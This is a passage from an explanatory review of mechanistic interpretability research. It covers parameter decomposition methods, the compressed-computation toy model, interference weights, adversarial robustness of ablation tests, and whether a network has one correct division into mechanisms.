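Their explanation starts with the residual stream. The 100 random directions are nearly perpendicular, but not exactly. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically have an overlap of about 1/√1,000, or 0.03. When the network reads off output 1, it gets x₁ plus about 3% of every other input that is on, with varying signs. The correct answer contains none of this leakage, so the MLP layer has to cancel it as well as computing the ReLU. Its real task is

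y = ReLU(x) + Mx,

where M is a 100 × 100 matrix that holds the leaks with their signs reversed. Bhagat and colleagues call it the mixing matrix.

They replaced the original network with a single MLP layer trained directly on this task. With the original M, the layer gave the same results as the network of Braun and colleagues. They could then change M without changing anything else.

The comparison depends on the error of a layer that handles 50 inputs perfectly and ignores the other 50. When an ignored input is on, x is negative half the time, and the target is then zero. When x is positive, the average of x² is 1/3. The mean squared error for an ignored input is therefore 1/6, or 0.167, and the average over all 100 inputs is 0.083.

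With the mixing matrix M set to zero and inputs rarely on, the trained layer's error did not fall below 0.083. With a random M it did, and the error kept falling as the typical entry of M grew to about 0.03, then rose again. To test whether mixing had only helped training find a good solution that would also work without it, Bhagat and colleagues took a layer trained with mixing and continued its training without mixing. Its error immediately went back to 0.083.

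The weights also reflect M. The directions that the neurons read and write lie mostly in a 50-dimensional space determined by M, and the product of the layer's two matrices has entries that closely follow those of M. Bhagat and colleagues also built a layer by hand from M alone, with no information about the ReLU targets. They factored M into two thinner matrices, one mostly free of sign constraints and the other with no negative entries. This layer beat 0.083 over a range of mixing strengths.

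The hand-built layer doesn't do as well as the trained one, and its weights are less sparse, so the explanation is incomplete. The figure of 0.083 is exact only without mixing, and Bhagat and colleagues did not work out how well a layer that ignores half the inputs could do if it also adjusted for M. But neither limitation affects the most important result, that the advantage disappears when M is zero.

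### Did the methods pass the wrong test?

Researchers graded APD and SPD against an expected answer of 100 mechanisms, each computing one ReLU function. If Bhagat and colleagues are right, that answer misdescribed the network, because much of what the layer had learned was a way to cancel leaks between inputs, which neither method revealed.

The methods have a partial defence. Braun and colleagues had suspected that the model might not be computing in superposition, and chose the term "compressed computation" to avoid claiming that it was. The SPD paper cites an earlier version of the criticism in a footnote. The division of the input matrix could also be correct even if the description of what its pieces do is wrong. The residual stream has ten times as many dimensions as there are inputs, so a rank-one piece can read one input and ignore the other 99 completely. When only input 42 is on,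 only the piece that reads it has any effect, whatever the neurons do with the result.

I think this defence keeps the decomposition valid but weakens the test. Any layer that received 100 rarely active inputs and made some use of each, even one that only computed Mx, would have the same 100 pieces in its input matrix. Finding the pieces is therefore little evidence that a method can separate nonlinear functions that share neurons, which is what the toy model was supposed to check. This doesn't affect the results on stored features.

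### Decomposing only three inputs

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) uses the same toy model to test a method that decomposes only what a network needs for chosen inputs. Each weight matrix also gets one catch-all piece, of any rank, that holds everything else. On the chosen inputs, an adversary removes whatever amount of the catch-all does the most harm, so the ordinary subcomponents have to produce the output without it. The catch-all stays on for all other inputs.

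For the chosen inputs 5, 10 and 15, the method found exactly three subcomponents in the input matrix, one for each input. It took about 500 training steps, compared with about 2,500 for all 100 inputs, and needed room for only five subcomponents.

The agreement shows that these three pieces don't depend on how the method divides the computation for the other 97 inputs, even though in principle a change to one part of a decomposition could change the rest. But it isn't independent evidence that the pieces are mechanisms, because both methods define a mechanism in nearly the same way, and both would find one piece per input in this matrix for the reason just given.

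Vigouroux and Sharkey made a similar comparison on the small language model that VPD decomposed, where nobody knows the right answer. They used two prompts from Python code, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with "np" and "pd". Decomposing both prompts together gave 77 subcomponents. They also decomposed each prompt separately, and 18 of the 77 closely matched a subcomponent only from the numpy prompt, 19 only from the pandas prompt, 32 from both, and eight from neither. Two runs from different random starting points also agreed well, especially about what each subcomponent reads. Such agreement doesn't show that a method is correct, but a method that gave unrelated answers each time would be hard to trust.

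### Which pieces belong together?

Tests of grouping have the same answer-key problem. William Mayner has posted a preliminary comparison of ten grouping rules on Goodfire's sharing site. Goodfire is the company where several of VPD's developers work. One rule groups subcomponents that the network needs on the same inputs, a kind of joint activity that VPD's description-length rule also relies on. Another uses Fisher geometry, which measures how sensitive the output is to each weight, to group subcomponents if small changes to them would change the output in similar ways.

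Mayner had predicted that Fisher geometry would perform best. In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, he tested the rules on 20 decomposed compressed-computation toy networks and set the number of groups for each rule in advance. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance, joint activity scored 0.99 and Fisher geometry scored −0.01.

The result is less decisive than it looks. In the networks with several layers, the answer key puts two subcomponents in the same mechanism if they serve the same input in different layers. Such subcomponents are needed on the same inputs, so the key nearly restates the joint-activity rule. The test also gives the rules the correct number of groups, so it doesn't check whether they can determine how many mechanisms there are.

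On 27 artificial decompositions with groups planted in advance, the ranking reversed: Fisher geometry scored 0.36 and joint activity about 0. Mayner warns against treating this as evidence that Fisher geometry is better, because the activity scores contained no usable information about the planted groups. Joint activity did much better in another set of constructed cases, where unrelated inputs triggered pieces with the same effect on the output. The ranking therefore depends partly on the kind of group planted.

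Mayner then applied the rules to VPD's decomposition of the language model, where the correct grouping is unknown. He compared how much the model's predictions worsened when it kept only some of the groups, and they worsened least with groups based on joint activity. For the prompt "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", the groups selected under this rule restored almost all of the model's preference for "her", while those from two other rules, both based on sensitivity, restored none of it. This supports joint activity as a practical choice for that model, though the pronoun test had only 16 prompts and the sensitivity-based groups disturbed unrelated text less.

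### Testing without an answer key

For most networks, a definition cannot be checked against a list of known true mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues remark in the VPD work that one first has to accept that networks other than toy models have true mechanisms at all. The remaining test is whether the proposed pieces behave as mechanisms should.

#### Reconstruction

A decomposition that can't reproduce the network's output must have missed something. Reproducing the output is not enough, though, because the lookup table did so perfectly with invented pieces. The result also depends on how hard one tries to break the decomposition. After 20 steps of adversarial search, the masked language model's predictions differed from the original's by a KL divergence of 0.83. The divergence rose to 3.8 after 80 steps and to 40 after 320, compared with 67 when every weight matrix is deleted. Nobody has settled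 how many steps a good decomposition should withstand, so these figures are more useful for comparing decompositions than for certifying any one of them.

Reconstruction on a few inputs is an even weaker test. Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed a 12-layer model using only the numpy and pandas prompts, without the catch-all piece. The subcomponents reproduced both completions, but removing almost any of them damaged the model's predictions on ordinary text. The two prompts use only a small part of the activation space, and training had not constrained the subcomponents outside it.

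#### Intruder detection

The intruder test measures whether a piece responds to inputs that have something in common. A language model is given five examples and has to pick the one that doesn't activate the piece, so guessing is right 20% of the time. VPD roughly matched ordinary transcoders on this test.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) reports much worse results for VPD on other models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai compared VPD with their own method, ASPD, which ties each rank-one piece of a weight matrix to one learned activation feature and switches both on together. They decomposed one matrix each from GPT-2 small, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-8B.

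| Model | ASPD | VPD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.22 |

VPD performed close to chance on the two larger models, even when Cao and colleagues ignored low importance scores, as the VPD paper had done. This is stronger evidence against using VPD on such models today than against its definition of a mechanism. On Gemma, two VPD subcomponents were active together on an average of 44% of the tokens where either was active. That much overlap fails VPD's own standard, which suggests that the training went wrong.

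The intruder test also doesn't measure whether the network uses a piece. ASPD scores well even though it omits the requirement that the pieces sum to the weights and the training against removing pieces in arbitrary combinations. A real mechanism could score badly if it served several unrelated purposes.

Cao and colleagues also removed pieces to test whether the effect stayed within a chosen activation feature. On Qwen, removing ASPD's pieces did 6.7 times as well as removing random ones, and removing VPD's did slightly worse than random. This test does more than label the pieces, but its standard is a learned list of features, and the features on such a list depend on how many it holds.

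#### Known circuits

Sometimes researchers already know part of how a network works. A standard example is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, trained a transformer with two attention layers of one head each on a task that requires this. A special token appears once at a random place and again at the end, and the model must predict the token that followed its first appearance. The first layer must record, at the position of that following token, that the special token came just before it. The second layer must then attend from the final special token to that position and copy the identity of the token there.

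An extended version of SPD recovered these two steps. It used one subcomponent for each of the query, key and value matrices in the first layer, and one each for the query and key matrices in the second. The second layer's value matrix needed 11, with about five active at a time. Christensen and Smith think this is because this matrix has to distinguish 128 possible tokens, which takes more than one direction.

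The match was imperfect because the decomposition noticeably changed the first layer's attention pattern. The paper also says that the ground truth is hard to establish even in a transformer this small, and that most of its evidence comes from ablations. The known circuit consists of two steps, so comparing SPD's result with it can confirm that SPD found the right algorithm, but can't show whether the 11 value subcomponents are one mechanism or 11.

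Cao and colleagues used a more complicated known circuit, which lets GPT-2 small work out who receives something in a sentence where one of two names appears twice. They decomposed all 72 weight matrices into 442,368 components and found some that match the roles earlier researchers had assigned to particular attention heads. Removing one pair of query and key components largely suppressed the attention pattern of a head that helps the model avoid the repeated name. But they knew from the earlier work which heads to examine, and one component responded to any token after a name, although the known mechanism seemed to need something more specific.

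#### Predicting the effect of an edit

A harder test is to predict the effect of a change that the training never rewarded. In the 12-layer model, Vigouroux and Sharkey picked two pairs of subcomponents, one in an attention layer's value matrix and one in an MLP layer. Each pair had one member for numpy and one for pandas. They swapped the write directions within each pair and left the read directions unchanged. As they had predicted, the model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", while its predictions on most other text hardly changed.

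They tried the exchange only on these two pairs, and short memorised phrases are an easy case. Still, the result is good evidence that each subcomponent links what it reads to what it writes in the original model. We can't tell from it whether the value subcomponent and the MLP subcomponent for numpy are two mechanisms or two parts of one, because the exchange would work either way.

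## Does the interference between computations belong to any mechanism?

Computations that share weights disturb one another even when only one of them is in use. In the pentagon network, input 1 alone gives output 2 a value of 0.31, which the bias and the ReLU then remove. Larger networks have many such effects, and some reach the output. Anyone defining a mechanism has to decide whether these effects are part of one mechanism, part of every mechanism, or noise that belongs to none.

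Parameter components give an odd answer. Multiplying the pentagon's two matrices gives the overall weight from each input to each output:

U = WᵀW.

These weights are the overlaps between the pentagon's five directions. Each component holds one column of W and the matching row of Wᵀ, so the product WᵀW has 25 terms. Five of them combine the two halves of a single component. The other twenty are the interference, and each combines half of one component with half of another, so no single component contains any of the interference.

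### Two definitions of an interference weight

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, study the entries of U, which they call virtual weights because the network doesn't store them. Their note is informal and asks readers to have low confidence in it. It offers two main definitions. The first splits each virtual weight into two parts:

observed weight = ideal weight + interference weight.

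The ideal weight is roughly what training would produce if it could set every virtual weight separately. The second definition uses the change in the network's loss when we delete one virtual weight:

ΔL(Uᵢⱼ) = loss without Uᵢⱼ − loss with Uᵢⱼ.

A weight is real if ΔL is above a small threshold, which was 0.0001 in their tests. Otherwise it is interference.

For the pentagon, the ideal U is the identity matrix, so the first definition counts all twenty off-diagonal weights as interference. The second needs more work. Take the weight of 0.31 from input 1 to output 2, with the bias at −0.31:

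| Active inputs | Correct output 2 | With the weight | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 |

The weight helps on the second row and does equal harm on the third. If the two pairs are equally common, the effects cancel, and ΔL is zero apart from the rare cases where three or more inputs are on. The weight therefore also counts as interference under the second definition, although the correct output depends on it for some inputs.

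That verdict would change if inputs 1 and 2 were active together more often than inputs 1 and 3. The weight would then lower the loss on average and count as real. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes such constructive interference, in which correlated features are arranged so that their overlaps reinforce the signal. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) separates incidental interference from structural interference, where features share a subspace because they are related. We can't tell from the size of an overlap whether it is incidental or structural.

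Deleting weights one at a time also misses their joint effects. When inputs 1 and 3 are on, the pentagon's output is (0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0). If we could delete all twenty off-diagonal weights together, it would be (0.69, 0, 0.69, 0, 0), which is much closer to correct. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports a similar gain on a toy model from the Olah note, where zeroing all the virtual weights that its method ranked low gave a lower loss than the original model's. No change to the pentagon's stored weights could delete all twenty off-diagonal weights this way, because U has rank at most 2 and the identity has rank 5.

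In the simplest toy models, real weights are larger than interference weights, so a cutoff on size would separate them. Olah and colleagues then built a harder case, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a more complicated function, where the two kinds overlapped in size. They also trained pairs of models from different random starting points. In the simpler model, the real weights were clearly positive in both runs, while the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other. This supports calling the interference weights noise, though they can still do harm.

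The same note raises a problem for any method that assumes a network's weights are the sum of its mechanisms. Suppose a network must double two features but has only one dimension for both. It can store one feature as positive numbers and the other as negative, so that a single weight of 2 doubles either. If doubling each feature were a separate mechanism with its own weight of 2, the sum would be 4 instead of 2. We could call the shared weight one mechanism, but Olah and colleagues find this less natural when two computations share only some of their weights.

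### Interference in a small language model

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for the same thing in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder of 4,096 features and kept the transcoder's error as a separate correction. They then computed the roughly 331 million virtual weights that connect tokens, positions, features and output tokens.

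They adopted the second definition, under which a weight is interference if it is irrelevant or harmful, and measured the two properties separately. A weight's effectiveness is an estimate of how far the model's output probabilities would move without it. For a weight w that adds to the score of one output token, the formula is

effectiveness = ½ w² E[s² p(1 − p)],

where s is the activation of whatever the weight reads, p is the probability the model gives that token, and E is the average over the data. Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the weight is removed, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. On a token where the weight supports a wrong continuation, removing it changes the loss by

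ln(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))).

With w = 2 and s = 1, removing the weight lowers the loss by 0.30 if the wrong token has a probability of 0.3, but by only 0.0009 if it has a probability of 0.001. Training therefore exerts little pressure to remove a large weight that supports a very unlikely wrong token.

The model contains such a weight. After reading "ACETYLCHOLIN", which ends with the token "IN", the model correctly predicts a final "E". But the largest virtual weight on the direct route from "IN" to the output raises the score of "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Any effect this weight has makes the prediction worse. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN", because the model's other routes lower the score of "utions".

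Those other routes also make mistakes. Here the direct route scores "Mrs" highest, attention scores "ely" highest, and the MLP layer scores "ATION" highest. "E" wins because all three routes score it fairly highly. The correct answer thus depends on parts of the model outweighing one another's errors, and deleting one part could let an error in another change the output.

Useful and interfering weights do not separate cleanly. Turner and colleagues found both kinds at every size. The largest weights of a feature that responds to Chinese text were helpful, but those of a feature for the ends of French words were on Arabic script, where they were useless or harmful. Sorting by effectiveness worked better. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the least effective had almost no influence on the loss and the most effective were all helpful, but helpful and harmful weights were mixed in between.

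Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by about 0.01, out of a total improvement of about 4.9 over random guessing. Removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. In a second random sample, 47.6% of the weights were helpful on average, although many of their effects could not be distinguished from zero. If the weights' effects add up, keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would take an estimated 2.4% of the weights, and keeping 99% would take 13.6%.

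Turner and colleagues suspect that a better list of features would leave fewer weights to explain. But the ACETYLCHOLINE example doesn't depend on such a list, because its weight runs from one token to another. Turner and colleagues also expect APD and VPD to show similar interference once we multiply pieces from successive layers, as the pentagon's twenty cross terms suggest.

### How an adversary can add up the noise

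The answer is different under the causal definition. Bushnaq and colleagues show in a toy case that a fully strict version of the removal test can count nearly everything as used.

They consider a network with more circuits than neurons, like the ones Hänni and colleagues construct. Each inactive circuit adds a little noise, most of which cancels out. If an adversary removes only the circuits whose noise is negative, the remaining positive noise adds up, as in the earlier example with 100 unused pieces.

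Suppose that the active circuit contributes 1, and that the noise from each of N inactive circuits has size ε and a random sign. With everything in place, the total noise is typically about ε√N. After the adversary has removed the negative half, it is εN/2. The table holds the typical total at 0.1 by making each circuit quieter as their number grows:

| Inactive circuits | Noise from each | Typical total | Total after the adversary |
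|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 50 |

A network can work well whenever ε√N is small, but it passes the strict test only if εN is small. In the middle row, if we tolerate a change of 0.1, at most 200 of the 10,000 inactive circuits can count as unused, because an adversary could shift the output by 0.1 with those alone. The other 9,800 would be part of the computation on every input, and the description would be nearly as long as the network.

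Bushnaq and colleagues regard this as the wrong result, so they require the adversary, as mentioned earlier, to use the same masks for every input in a batch. This works well in the toy case because a circuit's noise is positive on some inputs and negative on others, so no single choice of masks suits them all. If the noise on 100 inputs is unrelated, the best shared masks raise the score by an average of about 0.4 in the middle row, compared with 5 when the adversary can tailor them to one input. The adversary can still easily exploit a systematic fault, such as the lookup table's extra components, because the fault does harm on every input.

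They base their argument for the restriction on how people would use a decomposition. Someone might want to erase a model's knowledge of biology by removing the subcomponents it needs only in biological contexts, while keeping the model working on everything else. A set of removals chosen for biology is very unlikely to line up with the noise on some unrelated sentence, and if it did, only the model's output on that sentence would get worse.

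### How much robustness is enough?

A long search breaks the published decomposition even though the adversary has to share its masks across the batch. The full results from Bushnaq and colleagues, for 128 sequences of 512 tokens each, fill in the figures given earlier:

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
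| 320 | 40.2 |
| All weight matrices removed | 67.2 |

Shared masks should already have removed most of the advantage of tuning to noise, so the collapse between 80 and 160 steps probably reflects real faults in the decomposition, not just the effect in the toy case. The researchers seem to agree, since they list it as a shortcoming and suspect that much greater robustness is possible. However, the noise in a trained model could be more similar across inputs than in the toy case, and nobody has measured how much of the divergence comes from that.

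There is also no obvious point at which to stop the search, because the divergence keeps rising, so someone has to choose how long to run it. If noise and genuine faults were easy to tell apart, the divergence might level off once the adversary had found all the faults.

Bushnaq and colleagues propose choosing a decomposition based on practical needs. It should withstand the removals we would realistically carry out on the inputs we care about. In the toy case, they accept that the inactive circuits are somewhat involved in the computation. But this involvement matters only for very particular removals on very particular inputs, so a description that omits the inactive circuits is mostly faithful and far shorter.

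This is sensible engineering advice, and we can make it precise by stating which removals and inputs we allow, and how large a change. Whether a piece counts as used is then a matter of fact, but the boundary of a mechanism depends on the user's purpose. The person erasing biology can leave the noisy circuits out of every other computation. A person studying adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly so that a network fails, may have to include them if interference weights are one cause of such failures, a hypothesis Olah and colleagues mention. The two could divide the same network differently on the same input without either making a mistake.

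The proposal also relies on harmful removals being rare, which is true only if people choose removals without regard to the noise. Researchers often let an optimiser choose. The pruning that kept six subcomponents for the princess sentence was one such search, and it left out much of the computation. An optimiser with a different goal could accidentally find the same settings as the adversary. "Removals we would realistically carry out" must therefore include whatever our search methods might find, which is hard to list in advance.

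We could try to choose the removals without mentioning anyone's purposes. We wanted robustness because explanations of single inputs should still work when merged, so perhaps we need to test only mergers. This restriction changes nothing in the toy case, because if each circuit explains some input, every combination of circuits is a merger of explanations, including the one that keeps all the positive noise. We would have to require that most mergers work and decide how many exceptions to allow.

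Bushnaq and colleagues also suggest a graded alternative to their current method, which sorts subcomponents into used and unused on each input, with few values in between. They propose training the method to predict a cutoff for each subcomponent, the level of accuracy at which a description must include it. A rough description would contain only the most important subcomponents, and more accurate ones would add the rest in order of importance, until the description reproduced the model's behaviour completely.

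In the toy case, such a scale would have an obvious gap between the active circuit and the inactive ones, but a trained model may have no gap. Turner and colleagues found that the effectiveness of the virtual weights from "IN" to the output varied by ten orders of magnitude, with no break between the effective weights and the ineffective ones.

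## Is there one correct division into mechanisms?

If the importance of a network's parts falls off smoothly, ranking them won't show where one mechanism ends. We can instead write down an algorithm for the task and define a mechanism as whatever part of the network carries out a given step. Causal abstraction is the usual framework for testing whether parts of the network carry out the algorithm's steps. An algorithm is an abstraction of a network if the two respond in the same way when we intervene on matching parts.

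### A mechanism as a step in an algorithm

Take a network that computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is 1. Two ReLU neurons are enough:

h₁ = ReLU(a + b), h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1), y = h₁ − 2h₂.

| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |

One algorithm for XOR computes "a OR b" and "a AND b", then outputs 1 if the OR is true and the AND is false. The first neuron is above zero exactly when the OR is true, and the second exactly when the AND is true, so each neuron looks like one step of the algorithm.

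The values could match by coincidence, without affecting the rest of the network. To check this with an interchange intervention, we run the network on one input, replace the activation of one part with its value on another input, and let the network finish. Then we make the same replacement in the algorithm and compare the answers. For example, on (1, 1) we can give the second neuron its value from (1, 0), which is 0. The output becomes 2, which we read as 1 because it is above ½. In the algorithm, the OR is still true and the AND is now false, so the answer is also 1. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. Here it is 100% for every choice of neuron and inputs.

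A different algorithm, which computes XOR in a single step and then copies the answer, also scores 100%. We can assign its one variable to the combination h₁ − 2h₂. To swap the variable, we change this combination and hold the perpendicular one, 2h₁ + h₂, fixed. Starting from (1, 1) and taking the variable's value from (1, 0), we get activations of 2.2 and 0.6 and an output of 1, as the algorithm requires. Every other swap also gives the required output, because the output depends only on this combination. So the hidden layer can be described as holding either two intermediate results or one finished answer. No input produces activations of 2.2 and 0.6, which may be a reason to prefer the first description, but the score doesn't reflect it.

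Splitting the weights into low-rank pieces doesn't separate the OR from the AND. Both neurons take a + b as input, so the input matrix has rank one and a single piece covers it. The neurons differ in their biases (0 and −1), which aren't in any piece of a weight matrix.

*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) treats the network as a structural causal model, a set of equations that each compute one variable from earlier ones, and counts each unit's equation as a mechanism. It doesn't require an algorithm chosen in advance. The method replaces some of the equations with a constant or a weighted sum of the units it keeps, then folds the result into the next layer's weights and biases. The smaller network consists of original units, so nobody has to search for a match between its variables and the old activations.

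Asiaee adds that networks with identical behaviour should get the same reduction, a requirement that any definition of a mechanism could adopt. Suppose we multiply the incoming weight and bias of our second neuron by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10. The output stays the same, but the variance of the neuron's activation rises a hundredfold. An existing method that keeps the units with the highest variance can therefore keep different units in two equivalent networks. In Asiaee's test, the overlap between the two kept sets fell to 0.35, about what random choice would give. Multiplying each unit's variance by the squared size of its outgoing weights cancels the rescaling, and with this correction the kept sets were identical.

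This requirement is hard to dispute for rescaling, but it would be too strong if applied to all networks with the same behaviour, because a lookup table and a network that does arithmetic can give the same answers in different ways. Treating each unit's equation as a mechanism also again raises the problem that neurons don't match steps one to one.

### How many explanations fit one network?

The XOR example had two rival accounts. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many such accounts there can be. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network is small enough to list every possible circuit, meaning every subset of neurons and connections that links inputs to the output.

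Researchers found 85 circuits that each still computed XOR perfectly after they removed the rest of the network. For each circuit, they listed every way to read its neurons as logic gates that was consistent with the activations, and found an average of 536 per circuit, or 45,543 in all. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that passed every interchange intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

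When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches for algorithms rose from 8 to about 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one such match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

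These totals overstate the disagreement in one way, because a working circuit and the same circuit with one harmless extra connection count as two. But Méloux and colleagues report that preferring simpler or sparser explanations didn't narrow them down to one. In the experiments on size, they also left out the larger circuits, so the true totals are higher.

Training a network of fixed size on up to four logic gates at once significantly reduced the number of explanations, though adding a fifth and sixth made no clear difference. A network that performs many computations with the same weights may therefore have fewer competing explanations than one with spare capacity. The tests used at most six gates and three neurons per layer, so they are only weak evidence about language models.

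### When the match can take any form

In our XOR network, each variable of the algorithm was a neuron or a weighted sum of neurons, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens if we allow any reversible function, called an alignment map, from activations to variables.

They proved that any algorithm for a task can then count as the algorithm of any network that solves it, under conditions that mostly seem mild. The set of inputs must be countable. Different inputs must produce different activations at every layer, and every output must be reachable from every layer. The network must also have enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order. Roughly, the map can identify which inputs produced a set of activations, then choose activations that make the network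 give the algorithm's answer. The map itself does the algorithm's computation, much as the lookup table did in the removal test.

A proof that such a map exists doesn't show that anyone could learn one from data, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps and scored them on new examples. One task was to determine whether two pairs of items match, meaning that the items are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With linear maps, the intermediate results seemed to fade by the third layer of a small trained network. With more powerful maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so the apparent location of the steps depended on the map. Powerful maps also scored over 80% on a network with random weights. They failed on one algorithm, which begins by copying the first item. That algorithm scored about 50% with every map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited size of their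 maps.

They then tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. After a sentence in which two friends, Juana and Kristi, find a mango, the model should complete "Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The algorithm's one intermediate step records the order in which the two names appear. Nonlinear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to models with random weights, and could also match it to the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task. This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

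Linear maps behaved better here. In the largest model, they came close to a perfect match only as the model learned the task, which suggests that they were detecting something it had learned. But allowing only linear maps doesn't make the answer unique. Our second XOR algorithm needed only a linear map, and Méloux and colleagues found their 159 matches without any learned map. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because some networks probably store information nonlinearly, and there is no principled rule for how complex a map may be.

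### Do these results apply to pieces of the weights?

The theorem doesn't apply directly to parameter decomposition, which has no alignment map. Removing some pieces changes the network's weights, and we then run the same network with the new weights. We could still make a mistake later, when we describe what a piece does and match it to a step in an algorithm.

Requiring the pieces to sum to the weights wouldn't eliminate any of the 85 circuits, because a circuit and everything outside it always sum to the whole network. The stricter removal test might eliminate many of them, because Méloux and colleagues tested each circuit only by removing everything outside it at once.

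For a fixed list of pieces, more than one minimal set can pass the stricter test on the same input only if some piece backs up another. Suppose that two different sets both pass, and that both are minimal, meaning that neither would pass with a piece taken away. Let A be a piece in the first set but not the second. We can remove A safely while the second set is in place. But the first set fails without A, so the network must need A under some combination of removals, and that combination must include part of the second set. A is therefore a backup for something in the second set.

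So once we have the list of pieces, the division on a given input is nearly unique. We have more freedom in choosing the list. We saw this with the identity matrix inside the pentagon network, where any two perpendicular pieces sum to the matrix and every such pair does equally well on the removal test.

### Agreement between repeated decompositions

Retraining a method from a different random start shows whether it makes that choice the same way each time. SPD did so on toy models of stored features, and two runs of Vigouroux and Sharkey's method on a pair of Python prompts also agreed well.

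Bushnaq and colleagues also examine how geometrically consistent VPD's results are across random seeds. A score for this consistency means little unless we know what unrelated pieces would score.

A low score could also have a harmless cause. Suppose one run splits the 2 × 2 identity matrix along the axes and another splits it at 45 degrees. If we treat each piece as a list of four numbers, the cosine similarity between any piece from one run and any piece from the other is exactly 0.5, even though both pairs of pieces sum to the same matrix. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports a similar pattern in sparse autoencoders, whose unstable features rarely reappear in a new run although the subspaces they span do. A fair comparison of decompositions should therefore match groups of pieces as well as single ones. If the groups differed too, it would be much harder to argue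 that the method had found the network's own divisions.

### Machinery that is always on

Parameter decomposition assumes that a network doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input. Bushnaq and colleagues state this assumption and say that a network without this property couldn't be divided into separate functional units. But their language model uses some parts on almost every token. In the second attention layer, the model needs one query subcomponent on 96.7% of tokens and one key subcomponent on 99.8%. Together, these direct attention to recent tokens.

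The same query subcomponent also works with a second key subcomponent, which responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks and matters on 16% of tokens. Together they direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text. If we group pieces by the inputs on which they matter, the query belongs with the key that is always on, and the punctuation key stands alone. If we group them by steps in an algorithm, looking at recent tokens and looking for a boundary are two steps, and the query belongs to both. A division that puts each piece in exactly one mechanism can't represent this second grouping.

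Pieces that are always on raise another difficulty, because a network can need one that has little to do with the task. When the model closes the bracket in "<u, v", removing all but one of the relevant output subcomponents of the last attention layer lowers the probability of ">" only from 0.547 to 0.498. Removing the one that remains destroys the prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues think this subcomponent acts like a bias that sets the typical size of activations, and that it has no sophisticated role in the computation.

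Philosophers of science know this problem from biology. A person can't complete a word without a working heart, but the heart isn't part of the mechanism for completing words. In *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver described mechanisms as entities and activities organised to produce regular changes from start to finish. Craver later proposed a test called mutual manipulability, under which a part belongs to a mechanism if changing the part changes the behaviour and changing the behaviour changes the part. The heart fails this test because, although stopping it stops word completion, starting a word-completion task does nothing specific to it.

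Besides ablation, this test requires comparing prompts that have an open bracket with similar prompts that don't, to see which subcomponents respond to the bracket. The subcomponents specialised for angle brackets should respond, while the one that acts like a bias probably wouldn't, which would make it a background condition and not part of the mechanism for closing brackets.

The test doesn't help with the query and key that attend to recent tokens. Almost every input requires that behaviour, so we can't change the input to switch it off and then observe the parts. We have to fall back on ablation, or on studying how the parts interact.

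### Redundant copies

Given a list of pieces, backups are the only source of ambiguity that the strict removal test leaves. In the earlier example, A and B each add 1 to a total that later layers cap at 1, so it is arbitrary which one VPD counts as used.

An interchange intervention gives a clearer answer. Suppose A and B both signal that a feature is present. If we run the network on an input with the feature but give A its value from an input without it, the total is still 1 because of B. The network therefore behaves as if the feature were present, although under the algorithm it should now be absent. The swap works in both directions only if we change A and B together, so by this definition the mechanism is the pair.

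The location of the copies also matters. If two copies of a rank-one piece are in the same matrix, they add up to a single rank-one piece twice as large, and nothing in the weights shows that there were two. If they are in different layers, they remain separate pieces, and whether they count as one mechanism depends on the grouping step.

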